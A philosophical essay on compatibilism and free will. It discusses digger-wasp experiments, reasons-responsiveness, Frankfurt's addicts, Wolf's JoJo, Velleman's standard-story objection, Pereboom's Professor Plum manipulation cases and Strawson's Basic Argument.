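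We have blind spots too. In *La Mettrie's Objection*, Comstock collects evidence that people control themselves much as other mammals do, mostly without conscious thought. In one of his examples, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease threatening 600 people. Given a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and the same gamble, and 78% gambled. Both groups had the same options, so the wording should not have mattered. Some of Comstock's other evidence is weaker, including a 1972 study in which shoppers who found a coin in a payphone were far more helpful, a result that later researchers failed to reproduce.

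Still, people discovered the effect of wording, and someone who knows about it can compare both versions before deciding. Wooldridge's wasp could never find out about her routine. This difference is one of degree, as Dennett accepts. He tells Cashin-Garbutt in *Tackling the hard questions of neuroscience* that free will has to do with control and that there are many degrees of autonomy.

### What real wasps do

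The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre first performed the experiment and published it in 1879. Keijzer reread his account and found that Fabre had reported two different results. In one colony every wasp he tested kept returning to check, including one he tried forty times. In another colony, a wasp of the same species gave up the routine after two or three trials, seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same sooner or later. At a third site the wasps went back to check every time. Fabre decided that the clever colonies were exceptions, which suited his view that God had fixed the instincts of each species.

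George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who admired Fabre but disagreed with him, tested a wasp of another species around 1900. The first four times they moved her grasshopper, she checked the burrow again, but then she dragged the grasshopper in without checking. The next day she again stopped checking after four moves, and on the last day of the experiment after seven. The 1931 book mentions this result immediately after the cogwheels. Wooldridge left out both the result and Fabre's name, and Keijzer found that later philosophers and cognitive scientists relied on Wooldridge alone.

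Later studies also found both persistence and change. G. P. Baerends, working on a related genus in the 1930s, saw up to twenty repetitions before a wasp broke out of the loop. Walter Teschner confirmed that figure in 1959, but found that wasps of another species repeated the visit only three or four times. He also noticed that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round so that they can drag the prey in backwards, which makes the second visit part of their method. One wasp on a steep, sandy slope lost her caterpillar six times because it slid away before she could grab it. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, hauled it above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

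The most systematic test was part of a five-year study that Jane Brockmann published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 places around the burrow. Twelve wasps went back in to check all 15 times, ten broke the routine by dragging the prey in, five stopped looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck.

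These findings undermine the story but not Dennett's diagnosis, which is about what we would think of a wasp like Wooldridge's, whether or not such a wasp exists. They even support the diagnosis, because in one experiment some wasps changed their behaviour and others didn't, though as far as anyone knows the behaviour of all of them was caused. So being caused does not explain why some of them were stuck.

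The objector loses more, because the wasp is no longer an obvious example of an animal as rigid as a cogwheel. Step (4) is true of cogwheels, but it is doubtful whether it applies to a wasp that can brake a sliding caterpillar with her legs. Some philosophers, including Helen Steward, count many animals as genuine agents. However, the studies do not show that wasps weigh reasons. Dropping a visit after four trials might need only a simple internal switch. Baerends explained both the repetition and the escape from it by internal states, each of which limits the actions available to the wasp. But the same wasps, unlike any cogwheel, could look once into each of several nests, remember how many caterpillars remained, and bring the right number the next day.

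### Responding to reasons

"Sensitivity" is too vague to settle how the wasp differs from Ines, since even a thermostat is sensitive to something. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of the relevant kind, which they call guidance control, in a 1998 book. Their chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (online edition 2012) begins with the rough idea that an action shows guidance control when it comes from "the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism". By "mechanism" they mean the process that leads to an action, such as deliberation or habit, not the thesis of mechanism.

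Reasons-responsiveness is control by a process that would produce different behaviour if there were different reasons. It combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. One can be damaged more than the other, as a patient known as EVR shows. *Mechanism's Bugaboos*, a draft lecture on mechanism and human dignity, reports that his IQ stayed at about 140 after surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobes. He often knew what the rational choice would be but did something else. His receptivity seems to have survived the operation better than his reactivity.

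Fischer and Ravizza's final account requires more receptivity to reasons than reactivity to them. The reasons that the process would lead someone to recognise must form a pattern that others can understand, and must include some moral reasons. A hiker who would turn back for light rain but not for a thunderstorm has not grasped why rain is a reason to turn back. Reactivity requires only that in at least one possible situation with sufficient reason to act differently, the same process would lead the person to act differently for that reason. This requirement is weak because people often see what they ought to do and fail to do it. If responsibility required them to act on every good reason they saw, their failures would always excuse them.

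Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, because a mechanism could respond to reasons without being hers. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for what it does. As they grow up, they do this by coming to see, on appropriate evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others can fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Ownership therefore depends on the agent's history as well as how she works now.

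The account requires an agent to recognise reasons, which a thermostat doesn't do, even though it serves people who do. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating because the room is at 18. It would have left the heating off if the room had been at 22, so its behaviour varies with circumstances. But it would also turn on the heating if everyone had moved out, or if someone had put ice against the sensor. Temperature affects its behaviour only because its makers connected the sensor to a switch, and nothing else can affect it.

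The wasp's behaviour depends on much more, including where her prey is, what the burrow is like and, in Baerends's species, how many caterpillars she left there yesterday. In Wooldridge's story, having just checked the burrow thirty-nine times would not affect what she does next. In Brockmann's study, such repetition affected some wasps but not others. Perhaps a real wasp has a small degree of something like receptivity. But no change in what she owes to others would change what she does, and she does not regard herself as answerable for her actions.

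Now suppose Ines has promised to work a colleague's Saturday shift before she leaves, so that he can watch his son play in a football final. Her sister then offers her a concert ticket for the same evening. Ines would rather go to the concert, but she works the shift. If the match had been cancelled and her colleague had released her from the promise, she would have gone to the concert. If her sister had been taken ill, she would have called him to explain and tried to find someone else to cover. A better seat would have made no difference. These responses all follow from her understanding of what a promise is and what can outweigh one. She also expects her colleague to be angry if she simply doesn't turn up, and thinks he would be entitled to be.

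All this can be true if determinism is true. Guidance control, as *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* explains, requires only that the process that led to the agent's action was suitably responsive to reasons, not that she could have done something different. Whether the process was responsive depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, not on whether the actual circumstances settled what happened. The account also handles the man with the bowl of red sweets better than the conditional analysis does, because if his aversion would defeat every reason for taking one, he is not reacting to reasons.

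According to *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014), the philosopher Alfred Mele argued that this requirement for reactivity is too weak. He imagined an agoraphobic man who has not left his house for ten years. The man would not go next door even for his daughter's wedding, but he would run out if the house caught fire. His mechanism therefore reacts to at least one reason for leaving, so the account seems to make him responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza reply that a mechanism able to react to one reason is able to react to any. This is hard to accept about a phobia, since terror of a fire may drive someone out when love for his daughter cannot. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues for a much stronger requirement. Where to set the bar remains disputed, but any reasonable requirement would include Ines and exclude the thermostat.

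### A more complicated cogwheel

The objector can accept all of this and reply that a more complicated cogwheel is still a cogwheel, just as a clock with ten thousand more wheels is still a clock. Ines responds to more things than the wasp, and the wasp to more things than the thermostat, but each response follows from the parts and what acts on them. On this view, calling one of them "sensitive" only describes a more complicated mechanism.

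Adding wheels does not produce agency. *Mechanism's Bugaboos* agrees, from the other side of the argument, that responsible agency takes the right kind of complexity, not just a lot of it. A cathedral clock may contain far more metal than a wasp has tissue and still do the same thing whatever happens around it. The lecture leaves open what the right kind is, because it holds that we do not yet know enough, but it suggests that emotion working together with reason is part of it, as EVR's case indicates.

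Dennett describes people as information-processing systems. One difference between such a system and a gear train is that a wheel can pass on no more energy than it receives. *Daniel Dennet on the Illusion of Uncaused Acts* includes a passage from *Elbow Room* explaining that in an information-processing system, a tiny amount of energy can carry a great deal of information, which calls up other information stored long before. The job offer weighed only a few grams, but it moved Ines to another city because of what she remembered and cared about. A thermostat also uses a small signal to control a large boiler, so amplification alone is not enough. It also matters what information the system stores and how flexibly the system can use it.

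Differences in control also matter to us in ordinary life. Parents choose a babysitter who will notice if the baby stops breathing properly, and they do not ask whether her noticing will have causes. When dementia takes away a woman's ability to follow a conversation and change her mind, her family grieves over the loss of responsiveness, even though she was just as subject to causes when she was well. Dennett calls what we should care about "the varieties of free will worth wanting", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the compatibilists who deny that meaningful free will requires the freedom to do otherwise. These examples count against step (6) as well as step (5), since a cogwheel lacks these forms of control and they plainly have value.

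Critics think Dennett has changed the subject. Miessler, in *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will*, says most people believe that a murderer, whatever his upbringing, had a real option not to kill, and that this is why they hold him wholly guilty. He quotes Dennett conceding that many people may think they have a kind of freedom they cannot have, but adding that there may be better kinds. The criticism has force when the issue is basic desert. If a man can deserve to suffer only if he could have acted differently given exactly the same past, then showing that he would have responded to other reasons does not show that he deserves to suffer. The criticism has much less force against the claim that Ines is an agent, because we don't need to settle what murderers deserve to see that she runs her life and a cogwheel does not.

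In *The Paradox of Freedom* (2025), Kokko distinguishes determinism among the smallest physical parts from determinism at the level of human choices, and argues that the first does not entail the second. Laws at the level of choices do limit how well people can respond to reasons. If it were a law that Ines accepts every job offer, whatever its terms, she would be in the same position as Wooldridge's wasp. Kokko thinks people are not fully free in this sense but can become freer.

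None of this explains how an agent could deserve credit for responsiveness she did not give herself. Natural selection produced the wasp's routines, a factory produced the thermostat, and Ines's grasp of promises came from parents, teachers and a brain that developed normally. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is meant to address this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* distinguishes internalist theories, which consider only what the agent is like inside, from externalist theories, for which her causal history also matters. The ownership condition makes Fischer and Ravizza externalists. But Ines's view of herself as responsible also has causes that go back to before her birth. Someone might even instil that view in a person on purpose, which is why philosophers imagine manipulated agents who respond to reasons perfectly well.

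Some agents are also more responsive than others, largely by luck. Fabre's quick wasps did not choose to hatch in the quick colony. A child to whom nobody ever kept a promise may grow up less able to see why promises matter, and she did not choose her upbringing. The control that Ines has and this child lacks is real and worth having, but it does not follow that either of them deserves the results of having or lacking it.

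## Frankfurt's addicts: when is a motivation the agent's own?

A person can see clearly what she has most reason to do and still do something else, because a desire she dislikes overpowers her. Step (1) is true of her, as it is of anyone, since her motivations cause what she does. But the desire that moved her may seem no more her own than a shove in the back. If none of an agent's motivations were her own, she would be very like a cogwheel. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, proposes an account of what makes a motivation a person's own. It was reprinted in Gary Watson's 1982 anthology *Free Will*.

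### Three addicts

In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat or sign a contract. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has a second-order volition.

Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire that is not a second-order volition is a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor wants to feel their craving because he thinks he would help them more if he knew what it was like. But he does not want the craving to make him take the drug, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. By contrast, a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to prevail over his other desires has a second-order volition. He must already want to concentrate, but that desire may or may not prevail.

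Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physiological condition, all of whom give in whenever the craving comes. The first, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He struggles against the craving but always loses. The second is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a creature with no second-order volitions. He may have the same two conflicting desires, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt thinks animals and very young children are wantons too. The third, the willing addict, is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

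| | Unwilling addict | Wanton addict | Willing addict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire that moves him | The craving | The craving | The craving |
| Desire he wants to be moved by | The desire to refrain | He has no view | The craving |
| Would the craving move him whatever he wanted? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does he have the will he wants? | No | The question does not arise | Yes |

Frankfurt holds that neither the willing nor the unwilling addict has free will. On his account, a person's will is free if she is free to have the will she wants, and the craving would move the willing addict even if he came to hate it. Unlike the unwilling addict, the willing one is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will" and may be morally responsible for taking it. The unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force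 that moves him is not his own, although the desire is literally his.

The willing addict is a harder case for Frankfurt than he suggests. Frankfurt says the man's craving moves him to act both because he is addicted and because he wants it to move him. But the addiction is enough by itself, so his approval may do nothing. If so, he resembles d'Holbach's swimmer, who consents to go where the current is already taking him. Frankfurt can answer that the approval would make a difference if the craving weakened, because the man would then try to revive it. That is a reason to think he would maintain the addiction, but a weaker reason to think he controls it now.

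### Taking a stand on one's motives

All three addicts satisfy step (1), and the same craving causes them to do the same thing. But it moves one against his will, another with his approval, and the third without his having any view of the matter. So we can't tell whether an action is someone's own just from knowing that "his motivations caused his action" or that "he passed on what he received".

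Unlike a cogwheel, a person can approve or disapprove of what moves her. Suppose Ines notices, while considering the job, that she partly wants to leave to spite her manager. She dislikes this motive and asks herself whether she would still go without it. She finds that the pay and her sister are reason enough, and signs. She doesn't need to examine her motives like this every time she acts. Frankfurt says that some people are kind when they want to be, without forethought or struggle, while others have to fight for it.

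An objector will point out that these attitudes have causes too. Ines may dislike spite because her grandmother did, in which case her second-order volitions are more cogwheels in the same mechanism. Frankfurt agrees that they may be caused. He thinks causes beyond anyone's control could conceivably determine which people have free wills, and he sees "no more than an innocuous appearance of paradox" in this. His theory therefore does not make anyone an ultimate source of her actions.

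Frankfurt asks why anyone should want the freedom that Chisholm describes. On Chisholm's view, a person who acts freely starts a chain of events that no earlier event caused. Frankfurt objects that Chisholm gives no reason to care whether we can do this, or to deny that a rabbit does it whenever it moves its leg. A man who miraculously started such a chain would notice no difference from moving his hand in the ordinary way. But it is obvious why people want the freedom that Frankfurt describes, since it satisfies their desires about what sort of person to be, and without it they watch themselves helplessly from the side. Magill's *Freedom and Experience* (1997) defends a related compatibilist view, on which someone has free will if she can do what she really wants because she really wants it.

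This is a good argument against step (6) because it identifies something valuable in agency that cogwheels lack and that does not require an uncaused beginning. But it does not show that an uncaused beginning would be worthless. A woman whose husband is secretly unfaithful may feel exactly as she would if he were faithful, and still care whether he is. Someone might likewise care whether her choices begin with her, even if it makes no difference to how choosing feels.

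### Why should a higher desire speak for the agent?

The weak point in Frankfurt's theory is the idea that an agent identifies with a desire by having another desire about it. Because a second-order desire is still a desire, an unwilling addict who can be at odds with his craving could presumably also be at odds with his wish to be free of it. Perhaps he thinks the wish is only the shame his church taught him. We might look for a third-order desire to settle whether he endorses the wish, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

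Watson pressed this objection in "Free Agency" (1975), which he also included in the anthology. He asked whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them but not caring which won. If so, adding them to the conflict would only "increase the number of contenders" and would not explain why any of them counts as his own.

Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with one of her desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question needs an answer. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, it would be silly to ask whether he wants to want that. In a later essay, Frankfurt compared him to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking, but it isn't arbitrary for her to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer.

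The comparison is a fair answer to the regress. However, the woman stops checking because she judges that the answer is right, and her judgement has authority because it responds to evidence, not because it stands one level above the sum. In Frankfurt's case too, the authority comes from the decisive commitment, and Watson saw no reason why someone could not commit herself directly to a course of action. Ines usually begins by asking whether the job is worth taking, not which of her desires should prevail. If she decides that it is, she also wants her desire to take it to prevail. On this view, her second-order volition follows from her judgement that the move is worthwhile.

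### Values and mere desires

Watson therefore replaced Frankfurt's levels with a distinction between valuing and merely desiring. He traced it to Plato, for whom reason is itself a source of motivation, and contrasted it with Hume's view that reason only works out how to satisfy desires that come from elsewhere. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. For a moment she wants to do it, but she sees no value in it, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

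Watson distinguished a man who gives up sex because he thinks a celibate life would be more fulfilling from a man who believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil. The first thinks he is giving up something worthwhile for something better, while the second thinks he is losing nothing. Conscience can be as foreign to a person as an appetite. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may feel a strong aversion to it long after she has stopped believing there is any reason to stay married.

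For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. She uses them, together with her beliefs, to judge what to do. Her motivational system is whatever actually moves her to act. She acts freely to the extent that her values can govern what she does, and when another motive overrides them, the obstacle to her freedom is her own will.

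This handles the problem of authority better than Frankfurt's levels do. We can ask whether Ines really endorses her belief that family matters more than money, but she can reject it only because of something else she values. She cannot step back from all her values at once, since she would then have no standpoint from which to judge.

Watson used the distinction to answer a challenge from Isaiah Berlin. If determinism is true, Berlin asked, what reason is there to hold ordinary people responsible and not kleptomaniacs? Watson replied that a kleptomaniac's theft is compulsive because his desire to steal operates independently of what he values, and that this would be so even if the desire arose at random. Determinism does not make anyone's actions independent of her values. This is the best short answer to the idea that a fully caused person acts compulsively in everything she does.

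Watson admitted that his distinction did not separate ordinary weakness from compulsion. A man who eats a third slice of cake against his better judgement acts against his values, as the kleptomaniac does, but few people would call him compulsive. People can also turn against values that still motivate them, as someone may recoil from his own materialism. Watson would say that a value someone disowns is no longer one of his values. But then we need to know what disowning involves, which is close to the question his theory was supposed to answer.

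### JoJo, the tyrant's son

In his introduction to the anthology, Watson raised a problem that he thought applied to his own essay as well as Frankfurt's. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from infancy, might act on exactly the desires they want to act on and also live up to their values. Neither theory considers how people acquired the attitudes that are supposed to make their actions their own.

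Susan Wolf gave this worry its best-known form in 1987. She imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch the daily work of government, and the boy grows up admiring him. As an adult, JoJo sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers without hesitation that he does.

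JoJo satisfies both theories. The desires that move him are the ones he wants to be moved by, and he acts on his values. Wolf still doubted that he is responsible for what he does, since it is unclear that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She thought the problem was his inability to see that what he does is wrong, rather than his not having chosen his deepest values, since nobody chooses those. On her account, a responsible person's actions must express her deepest values, and she must also be sane, by which Wolf meant able to know what she is doing and to tell right from wrong. Responsibility, on this view, doesn't require that we created ourselves, as long as we can understand and correct ourselves.

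Suppose that Ines has promised to work her colleague's Saturday shift, and that her upbringing has left her unable to break the promise without a good reason. She keeps it because she sees why promises matter. Few people would deny her credit on the grounds that she could not have done otherwise. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf holds that being unable to do wrong for this reason is not a defect in someone's freedom, whereas being unable to see what is right is a serious one. Causes beyond our control can therefore give us the capacities that responsibility requires, as well as take them away.

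David Faraci and David Shoemaker presented JoJo's story to survey participants in 2010 and argued that the answers did not support Wolf's claim that people intuitively regard him as not responsible. Her test also requires that there be facts about right and wrong that JoJo fails to grasp, and not all philosophers accept that such facts exist.

But even if Wolf is right, only JoJo's blameworthiness is in doubt. He plans, gives orders and gets what he wants, and he is clearly the agent who imprisoned his victims. The case shows that a motive can be someone's own without his deserving blame for it. It leaves open what to say about a person whose values someone else installed on purpose, as the neuroscientists do to Professor Plum.

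### The person as an arena

Frankfurt and Watson both assume that there is an agent, and ask which motives are hers. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), J. David Velleman asked whether there is an agent at all in what philosophers call the standard story of action, which owes most to Donald Davidson. In that story, someone wants something and believes that a certain action will get it for her. The desire and belief cause an intention, and the intention causes her body to move. Velleman objected that no person does anything in this story. Events take place inside her, but she serves only as "the arena for these events".

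This is a sharper form of the cogwheel objection. In step (3), the agent at least passes on what she received. In Velleman's version, her desires and intentions do even that. The problem doesn't depend on determinism, although Helen Steward argues that the agent has a role only if determinism is false. If Ines's desires had made her signature only 90% likely, the story would still consist of desires, an intention and a moving hand, with no mention of Ines doing anything.

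Velleman's example is a man who meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. His replies become sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that over the previous weeks his grievances had hardened into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had sharpened his remarks. The standard story fits this case, since his desires caused the decision and the decision caused his words, with no compulsion or brain disorder. Yet he may feel that he neither made the decision nor carried it out, and say that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

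Velleman inferred that the standard story leaves something out, since it can be true when the person takes no real part in what happens. He thought a scientific view of the world had no room for an agent who causes things in some way that desires and intentions do not, so he did not want to add one. He took the problem to be "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He looked for a mental state that does what we think of the agent as doing, just as a biologist explains digestion by finding the organs that do the digesting.

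### A motive that plays the agent's part

We think of an agent as able to step back from her desires, assess them and add her own support to one of them. Velleman therefore looked for the mental state that drives this assessment. It cannot be a second-order desire, because she can step back from that too, and she can also reject her own values. It must be a state she cannot disown while remaining an agent, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

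Invented numbers can illustrate how this is supposed to work. Suppose that Ines's dread of moving has a strength of 5 and her wish to go has a strength of 4. These two desires alone would keep her at home. But she judges that she has better reason to go, and her desire to act on the better reasons, with a strength of 2, adds to her wish to go. Together they outweigh the dread by 6 to 5. An observer who knew only about the dread and the wish would have the impression that Ines herself had stepped in.

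This desire is one more motive, as the objector will say, but an unusual one, because nothing fixes in advance which side it will support. If Ines had judged that she had better reason to stay, it would have added its force to that of the dread. Velleman's idea also explains why she never leaves her own agency when she steps back from her motives. If she asks whether she ought to care about reasons, she is asking for a reason, so the desire she is questioning moves her to ask.

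Velleman (2014), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues more generally that acting for reasons depends on action having a constitutive aim, which determines what counts as success in action as such. Similarly, someone who pushes chess pieces about without any regard for checkmate is not playing chess, even badly. Schapiro (2014), in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, agrees that we must continually work to achieve our agency by guiding ourselves according to its aim, whereas a cogwheel has no such work to do.

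However, an agent can probably disown even the desire to act on reasons. A woman whose father made her justify everything she did might hear his voice in her need for good reasons, and wish she could go out dancing without first making a case for it. Velleman can reply that if she objects to the habit because it spoils her life, she is objecting for a reason, and so is still moved by the desire she objects to. But this shows only that she cannot escape the desire while she is arguing against it. The unwilling addict cannot escape his craving either, and that does not make it his own. Reflection may require the desire to act on reasons, but that desire may still feel to her like something her father put there.

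The proposal does not help with JoJo either. He may care a great deal about acting on the strongest reasons and believe that his whims supply them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Michael Bratman gives up the search for something nobody can disown. He holds that a person's policies about which desires to treat as reasons can express her own standpoint, partly because they help unify her life over time. A recovering alcoholic may have a policy of giving her thirst for whisky no weight when she plans an evening. The policy is her standpoint now, even though she could revise it next year. This seems right, and it removes one motive for Velleman's proposal, because we do not usually think that a commitment has to be irrevocable to be someone's own.

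Alfred Mele objects, more basically, that a desire cannot literally be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. He also thinks that Velleman draws the wrong lesson from people who are at odds with their motives. The resentful friend took part in the quarrel, though in a defective way, and it is still the unwilling addict who finds a dealer, counts out the money and fills the syringe. On Mele's view, the agent is simply the human being who acts, and the standard story is meant to describe what it is for her to act intentionally, not what it is for her to act at her best.

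In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby rejects the standard story itself and calls Velleman's extra desire "too little too late". It is too little because agents are whole human beings, not the inhabitants of their minds. It is too late because human beings are already involved in the deciding and wanting that lead to their actions. She points to things people do without weighing their values, such as putting on a coat, leaving the office and buying a newspaper before the bus comes. These actions are not defective, and nobody thinks they need an extra mental state to make them somebody's.

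Hornsby believes that no arrangement of states and events, described without mentioning a person, could amount to a person's doing something. In her account, someone raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it, so that it goes up because she tried. She admits that this is circular, since it uses the idea it is supposed to explain. It is a good description of raising an arm, but it doesn't explain how a collection of nerves and desires could have such a capacity.

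We can accept Mele's answer and continue that inquiry. The standard story already includes the agent, since the desire is Ines's wanting to live near her sister, and the intention is her having made up her mind to go. She seems to vanish because we look for her as a separate item between the two. Once we have described her wanting, thinking, deciding and signing, we have described everything Ines does, just as we have described everything a chess player does in a game once we have listed all her moves.

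## Professor Plum: does a caused agent differ from a manipulated one?

If an agent is simply the human being who wants, thinks and decides, then Ines decided for herself to take the job. But suppose someone who wanted her signature had secretly given her the wants that led her to sign. She would have thought the offer over just as carefully, yet many people would hesitate to say she signed freely. Incompatibilists build an argument on this hesitation. They describe a person who meets every condition that compatibilists set for free action, but only because a manipulator arranged it. Then they argue that, if determinism is true, ordinary causes do to all of us what the manipulator does to this person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Free Will* lists the comparison between manipulated and causally determined agents as one of two questions that dominate the philosophical debate.

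This gives the cogwheel objector the best defence of step (5). Vihvelin could answer the comparisons with billiard balls and windup toys by pointing out that such things have no minds, but a manipulated person has a mind and uses it.

### Four versions of Professor Plum

The best-known version of the manipulation argument comes from Derk Pereboom, a philosopher at Cornell University, who has been refining it since 1995. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal gain. In each case, something different causes Plum to reason selfishly.

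In Case 1, a team of neuroscientists can change Plum's brain states by remote control. Just before he begins to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without their interference he would have let her live. Turyn (2026, *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*) notes that in Pereboom's 2001 version the neuroscientists controlled Plum's brain from moment to moment. Critics, including Demetriou (2010, *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*), objected that Plum would not really be acting under such control, so Pereboom reduced the interference to a single button press.

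In Case 2, the neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and have left him alone since. In Case 3, his community instead trained him rigorously from childhood to reason this way. In Case 4, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, where ordinary causes have given him the same tendencies and lead him to the same decision.

In his chapter of Fischer, Kane and colleagues' *Four Views on Free Will*, Pereboom explains how Plum meets the main compatibilist conditions in each case. The murder comes from a lasting trait of his character, and he does not act on an irresistible desire, which should satisfy Hume. The desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by, as Frankfurt requires. He would have refrained if he had known that killing White would have much worse consequences for himself, so he is responsive to reasons in Fischer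 and Ravizza's sense. Pereboom still judges that Plum does not deserve blame in Case 1, because of what the neuroscientists did.

He then asks compatibilists to name a difference between the cases that would excuse Plum in one but not in the next. The neuroscientists act decades earlier in Case 2 than in Case 1, but it is hard to see why that would make Plum more blameworthy. A community replaces the neuroscientists in Case 3, but Plum had no more say in his training than in his programming. In Case 4 there is no unusual training, but Plum had no more control over the causes that remain. If none of these changes matters, Plum does not deserve blame in Case 4, and if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame for anything.

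The small steps between the four cases don't by themselves show that all four Plums deserve the same. Small differences could add up, as they do on a paint chart that runs from red to yellow although neighbouring shades look the same. Pereboom therefore also argues that the best explanation of why Plum isn't to blame in any of the cases is that causes beyond his control determine his decision.

Fischer worried that readers excuse Plum in Case 1 because they imagine that the button gives him an irresistible urge. Pereboom replies in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* with a numerical example. Suppose that in the actual circumstances it takes exactly 15 units of selfishness to make Plum decide to kill, and that the neuroscientists induce exactly 15 because more would be expensive. If a good journal had just accepted one of his papers, the decision would have required 16, and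 with 15 he would have spared White. So the induced selfishness would not have made him kill in all circumstances.

Eddy Nahmias raised a related doubt. We may excuse Plum because we assume that, had he been kinder, the neuroscientists would have manipulated him more strongly. Pereboom replies that we can suppose their equipment cannot produce more than 15 units. These changes answer the objections, but they also make the button seem more like an ordinary bad influence. If a letter from a journal that morning would have been enough to save White, it is less obvious that Plum could not help what he did. Pereboom expects some readers to waver here, and reminds them that the neuroscientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the murder.

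### The goddess and the zygote

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, discusses Plum alongside a case by Alfred Mele in which nobody ever interferes with the agent. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe and knows its laws and its present state. She works out that a particular zygote, if she creates it in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action in thirty years will bring the event about. She creates the zygote and then does nothing more. Ernie grows up, learns and makes decisions like anyone else, and one day he does what she planned.

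Many people think that Ernie is not responsible for that action. But he seems to differ from ordinary people in a deterministic world only in how his zygote came to exist. Suppose a goddess who wanted a particular contract signed had created Ines's zygote, atom for atom the same as the actual one. Every later moment of Ines's life would have been the same. She would have promised the same Saturday shift and missed her sister just as much. It is hard to believe that how her zygote was created determines whether she acts freely in her thirties.

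An incompatibilist judges the designed Ines unfree and concludes that the ordinary Ines is unfree too. Someone confident that the ordinary Ines signs freely can instead conclude that the designed one does as well. Turyn thinks people feel much less strongly that Plum is blameless when the manipulators only designed him than when they press a button as he deliberates, and that the argument from design alone is weaker as a result.

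Some philosophers suspect that we judge Ernie blameless because we blame Diana and wrongly infer that we can't also blame him. Mele answers by supposing that Diana is "stark raving mad" and so can't be blamed, which does not seem to change Ernie's situation.

### Nobody makes herself

Plum and Ernie are invented people in strange situations. The British philosopher Galen Strawson reaches a similar conclusion about everyone, without mentioning manipulators, in what is known as the Basic Argument. He set it out for general readers in *Luck swallows everything* (Times Higher Education, 1998).

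- (i) What a person does in a given situation follows from the way she is.
- (ii) So, to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in certain mental respects.
- (iii) To be ultimately responsible for the way she is, she must have intentionally made herself that way.
- (iv) But she could do so only in the light of preferences and intentions that she already had.
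- (v) To be ultimately responsible for the result, she must then be ultimately responsible for those earlier preferences too.
- (vi) So she must have intentionally given herself those as well, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without a beginning.
- (vii) Nobody can do this, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything she does.

Strawson accepts that people can change. Suppose Ines, a short-tempered student, taught herself patience over several hard years on the wards. Her wish to be patient, and the stubbornness that kept her at it, came from what she was already like. A classmate without that stubbornness gave up. Ines was lucky to be someone who makes such efforts, and Strawson concludes that luck "swallows everything".

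This does not depend on determinism. If a random event in Ines's brain had led her to be patient, she would be no more responsible for that than for her upbringing. Chisholm's proposal that she herself starts a new chain of causes doesn't help either, because we can still ask why she started that chain and not another. If the answer is that she is the kind of person who would, she needs to be responsible for being that kind of person.

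Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the blog post *The Ultimate Source* that an action need not have one true source. In his example, a man hesitates outside a burning orphanage, then runs in and carries out a toddler. He would have stayed outside if his parents had not taught him to help others. Yudkowsky holds that the man still made the decision, because he saw the fire and weighed the danger, and his parents did not. Events have long causal histories, so his upbringing and his decision can both have caused the rescue. Yudkowsky adds that being the ultimate source of oneself would require writing one's whole life without being influenced by it, which would be impossible even with a time machine.

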